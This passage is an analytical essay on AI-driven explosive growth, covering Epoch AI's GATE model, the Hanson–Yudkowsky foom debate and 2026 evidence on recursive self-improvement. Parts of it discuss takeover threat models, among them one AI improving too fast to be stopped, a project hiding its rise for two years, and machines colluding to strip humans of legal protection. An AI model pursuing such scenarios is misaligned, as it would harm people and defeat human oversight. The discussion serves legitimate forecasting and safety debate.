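The research group Epoch AI built these ideas into *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases AI's effective computing power, a measure that includes gains from better algorithms. This lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each. Output rises, and the economy invests part of the gain in more AI. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly and lets users add limits such as scarce natural resources.

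In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth in the model can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do 50 to 70%. When they added uncertainty among investors, weaker incentives for research and a rule that displaced workers never find new tasks, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

The elasticity in *GATE* is about 0.6, so bottlenecks are weaker than in Jones and Tonetti's model. But Potlogea and Ho found that much tighter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. The speed of automation probably matters more. Jones and Tonetti based their speed on what firms have done since 1950, while in *GATE* it depends on how much computing power the economy can buy.

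*GATE* also gives some results that are plainly wrong. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, and world growth in 2027 at 23%, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They suspect that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that investors may see something the model leaves out. That could be the need for robots, since Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing GATE* that the model assumes AI without a body can replace people at every task. The model is better evidence that partial automation could speed up growth a lot than it is for any particular date.

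### Organizations and demand

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that a standard textbook model can easily produce explosive growth, and they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and treat 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Faster growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on what machines make. It would also require enough buyers and investment, AI that automates research, and no cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their argument doesn't contradict Hanson's suggestion of a transition around 2075.

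The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They see this delay as a reason to redesign the trials and don't treat it as permanent.

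Hanson's growth model leaves out the delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because in it new machines are useful as soon as someone buys them. In his 2008 essay, he expected firms to put fast machine minds in key positions and sideline slow human committees and regulators. That could remove many of these delays, but only after people agreed to hand over the authority. Until then, a hospital or a ministry can use very capable AI and still take years to approve a change.

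### Trained models instead of emulated brains

In 2008, Hanson guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of reaching advanced machine intelligence within a century. He expected fast enough computers and scanners in a few decades, but thought good models of every type of brain cell might take longer. He thought other approaches were unlikely to succeed soon, including Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people had been entering by hand for 23 years. Companies build today's most capable systems by training them on large amounts of data, rather than by copying brains or entering facts by hand.

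Most of the growth argument still holds after this change. Hanson required only machines that do most mental tasks about as well as people, and his formula doesn't depend on how they work. He estimated that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy thousands or less. Like emulations, trained models are expensive to create, cheap to copy, and cheaper to run as computing costs fall.

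The plateau is harder to defend. An emulation would have roughly human abilities in every area, but the abilities of trained models are very uneven. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. With abilities this uneven, machines would take over some tasks early and leave others to people for years.

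One of Hanson's models ranks jobs by the human advantage over machines and supposes that this advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. With a thirtyfold difference, the same equations give about eight years, or twelve if output per person grew by only 3% a year. Uneven abilities therefore delay the change in his model by years rather than generations. With an elasticity well below 1, however, most of the gain would have to wait for the last few tasks, which are the hardest for trained models.

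## Would a new growth mode let one AI take over?

If machines speed up the economy, the gains could spread widely or go mostly to whoever builds the machines first. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson concluded from the historical record that early adopters of a new growth mode get ahead, but by less with each transition, and he suggested three reasons.

With each new growth mode, the economy has doubled in fewer human generations. If innovators keep their lead for a tenth of a doubling time and a generation lasts 25 years, the first foragers would have had 1,000 generations to outbreed their rivals, the first farmers would have had three or four, and the first industrialists would have had only a year and a half. Information has also become easier to share, so a new idea can spread without its owners displacing everyone else. Economies have also come to depend on one another, which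 makes it harder for a small group to displace the rest.

| Transition | Speed-up in growth | What happened to those who came late |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | About 150 times | Humans displaced their closest relatives, who could not copy them |
| Farming | About 250 times | Farmers took over some territory, and elsewhere locals copied them and interbred, in roughly equal measure |
| Industry | About 60 times | Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which gained more on outsiders |

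Farming sped up growth more than the arrival of humans did, yet latecomers fared better in the shift to farming. A larger jump in growth therefore doesn't have to make the gains more unequal.

Hanson expected only moderate inequality at the next transition, but his argument about generations may not apply to machines. If a machine could copy itself in an hour, a doubling time of one month would contain about 700 generations, compared with 36 in a doubling time under farming. Hanson acknowledged that this argument was sensitive to the length of a generation and considered his other two more robust.

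### Yudkowsky's objection

Hanson's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts they exchanged in 2008, along with later material. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful.

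Yudkowsky distinguished a process that designs things from the things it designs. Natural selection produced cats, but cats didn't change how natural selection works. A few of its products, such as sexual reproduction, did change it and made evolution faster. People have invented writing and science, but they still invent with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be different, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Past growth rates come from a time when the designer hardly changed, so Yudkowsky thought nobody could use them to predict growth once the designer changes substantially.

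He gave the example of computer speeds. Suppose human researchers double them every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months. The second would take nine, because they would be thinking twice as fast, and the third would take four and a half. The periods add up to 36 months, after which speed would be infinite. If s is the time the researchers experience and t is calendar time, both in suitable units, the continuous version is ds/dt = e^s. The solution is s = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches the constant C.

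Yudkowsky didn't believe these numbers, and he expected physical limits to end any such rise. He claimed only that research should go much faster when researchers can speed themselves up. He saw much room for improvement, since signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. In about 21 hours, a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing.

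In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared Hanson's forecast to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasts must be based on causes that stay the same when conditions change.

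Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes an outside view picks a different set of past cases. Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online critic chose failed prophecies of a new world. The outside view works well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's, but Yudkowsky thought it would work badly for something as new as a self-improving AI.

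His best argument against the forecast was that it depended too little on what caused the growth. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a self-improving AI should produce far faster growth. Hanson predicted a doubling time of about a month in either case. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, and that he was unsure which innovations would bring which growth rates. That is a fair defense, but it means we can learn little from the forecast about self-improving AI in particular.

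### Hanson's answers

Hanson preferred concepts that many researchers had already found useful. Economists had spent decades studying how whole economies grow, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own theory of design processes. Yudkowsky replied that economists had studied only humans, and that Hanson's growth model for machine intelligence was no better tested than Yudkowsky's example of computer speeds. Both points have merit, because economists have tested the kind of equation Hanson used, but nobody had tested it on an economy of machine workers.

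Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He took it to imply that the biggest jumps in growth came when the design process changed, through inventions such as writing and science. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help farming much. Hanson thought farming began when people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had also appeared many times before industry without transforming the economy. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

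Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his theory, and that he hadn't been thinking of farming when he wrote it. He said farming mattered because it fed a hundred times as many people, which put many more minds to work. He added that he was trying to measure how fast useful designs improve, which may not show up in population or output. This protects his theory from Hanson's test but removes much of the historical support it might have had. Hanson asked why we should expect such a change to cause the next speed-up if such changes didn't cause the past ones.

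For a closer parallel, Hanson turned to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, although it should have had a good chance of outrunning everyone else if improving its own tools were enough.

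Engelbart's project shows that a team can have a head start and a plan for self-improvement and still depend on thousands of small improvements by others. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that can redesign its own mind. He thought the project's self-improvement loop was too weak, because better tools left the researchers' brains as they were.

### The odds and the 2011 debate

In November 2008, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Both estimates were for hand-coded AI, so they don't carry over directly to today's trained models. Hanson was less sure of his own extrapolation, giving a 25% to 50% chance that the historical series would not continue roughly as before. So he thought the trend could easily fail without one AI suddenly becoming so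 powerful.

Hanson calculated that a foom would need more than sixty doublings in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take years to reach the critical point, and that a two-year rise after that point would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that people who noticed the AI one year into such a rise would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its work secret for two years.

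Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than those in the farming and industrial revolutions did. The audience favored the motion by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with twenty more people undecided.

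Much of the argument was about whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights or many small ones. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights. The first team to find the last one could pull far ahead. He pointed out that human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains and only about four times as large, yet humans came to dominate completely.

Hanson attributed this to culture. Once people had language, they could build up and pass on what they learned, and chimpanzees couldn't copy them. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of the thousands of things in it rather than any one feature of its plan. A new city with a better plan would still struggle to draw people away from it. He had calculated earlier that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would improve it only a million-fold, which he considered far too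 little for it to take over the world.

Hanson acknowledged, in answer to a question from the audience, that an AI is more likely to leave the others behind if it improves faster while everything else stays the same. Its advantage depends on its speed relative to how fast rivals learn and the economy grows. A year's lead, which is short in today's economy, would be very long in one that doubled every month.

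### Later positions

Yudkowsky restated the dispute as a question of how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. He called this k, a term from nuclear physics for the number of neutrons that each neutron in a reactor goes on to produce. In the first artificial reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If k for an AI is below 1, its improvements soon peter out. If k is slightly above 1, growth resembles Hanson's picture, in which the whole economy contributes and no single AI matters much. If k is far above 1, one AI may improve too fast for others to react.

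He supported a high k with evidence from evolution. Modern humans didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from its ape-like ancestors, so brains had not become drastically harder to improve. But natural selection may have become stronger over that period, and evolution is at best a rough guide to how hard the work will be for engineers.

Yudkowsky thought one AI would be more likely to break away if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret, and their systems were too different to share improvements. Growth would be more widely spread if many similar systems existed and selling an innovation paid better than keeping it private. He still expected a single winner, but Hanson's arguments and the faster progress of chess programs once developers shared their code had made widely spread growth seem more plausible to him.

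By February 2013, Hanson had become more modest about his historical evidence. He called it a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior" and accepted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But since so few factors had ever changed the growth rate, he saw no reason to expect this one to cause a foom unless growth research suggested it was unusually powerful.

### The evidence of 2026

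AI's development so far fits Hanson's view of concentration better than the view that one team's insight could give that team a lasting lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's best model just behind Anthropic's (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Hanson would expect this, since he thought ideas leak and rivals catch up.

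But Yudkowsky's theory allows for a close race until one AI crosses the threshold, when a small lead could become decisive. If a laboratory's AI doubled its abilities every month, a rival four months behind would have one-sixteenth of its ability. The gap in months might shrink as everyone sped up, though, as Hanson assumed when he made the length of a head start proportional to the doubling time. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models doesn't show the full gap between the laboratories.

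The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary from early 2026, described the major American laboratories as already automating large parts of their research. It predicted that each would have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers within a year or two. If they all do this at about the same time, AI progress could become much faster without any one laboratory getting far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky also expected less from additional minds than from faster or better-designed ones, so having many more AI workers would not by itself be a foom.

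In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents were completing more research tasks unaided, though they did much better at some kinds of work than at others. Yudkowsky would expect AI to do more of the work of improving AI as it approached the threshold. Hanson would also expect AI to do more of this work, and would expect its abilities to be uneven, because he thinks progress depends on many different abilities. But the share of tasks agents complete can double without doubling the speed of research if people still have to do the slowest parts.

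Google DeepMind looked more directly at the speed of progress and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Hanson would predict this, because the work has many parts and automating one shifts the bottleneck to the others. The result is evidence against a strong feedback loop at Google DeepMind in October, but not against a later one, because Yudkowsky expected little effect below the threshold.

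Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI may have begun to contribute more since the October report, or he may have used the term for any AI help with building the next model. The October report was directly about the speed of progress, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. It would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view if one laboratory's progress kept speeding up while rivals with similar computing power fell further behind.

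### Would people keep their property?

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that robots integrated into the economy would be unlikely to attack people, and that even a small share of the wealth would keep humans comfortable. Arithmetic supports the second claim. If the economy grew 4,000-fold in a year while people's share of it fell from 100% to 1%, they would still be 40 times as rich as before. In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson said that people in a world of brain emulations would all have to retire quickly but would be rich "collectively". People who owned nothing would benefit only if others shared with them.

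Hanson argued that machines would keep the peace with people because they would need property law to settle disputes among themselves. If they robbed or killed people, they would weaken the institutions that protected their own possessions. Yudkowsky thought that machines able to inspect each other's code could easily agree to deny people the law's protection while keeping it for themselves. Hanson replied that it was "far from easy" to coordinate on exterminating humans while preserving those institutions.

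Past transitions are only partly reassuring, because owners of old capital often lost control of it. Farmers took much of the land that foragers had lived on. In the industrial era, European settlers took land from the peoples of North America and Australia, and revolutionaries in Russia and China seized landlords' estates. British landowners did better, and some grew rich from the coal under their fields. They lived under the same law as the industrialists, which supports Hanson's emphasis on integration. But they also had great influence over Parliament, whereas Hanson expected machine minds to fill key positions in the new economy.

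Hanson's reasons for expecting moderate inequality also apply less to people than to competing companies. A laboratory can copy a rival's idea, but people can't install a better algorithm in their brains. Companies need one another's products, but an economy in which machines do all the work would need little human labor. Yudkowsky therefore warned that growth could spread widely among machines and still leave people behind.

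Hanson doubted that anyone would enforce a system that gave most future income to a few "ancients", his word for people who survive from an earlier era. He expected later generations to respect more limited rights, such as to land or sunlight, and thought these would give the ancients plenty to live on. But people own almost everything today, so their share would have to fall a long way before machines would tolerate it. Yudkowsky asked him how a poor majority of machines would replace the old legal system, and what they would be thinking as they did so. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.
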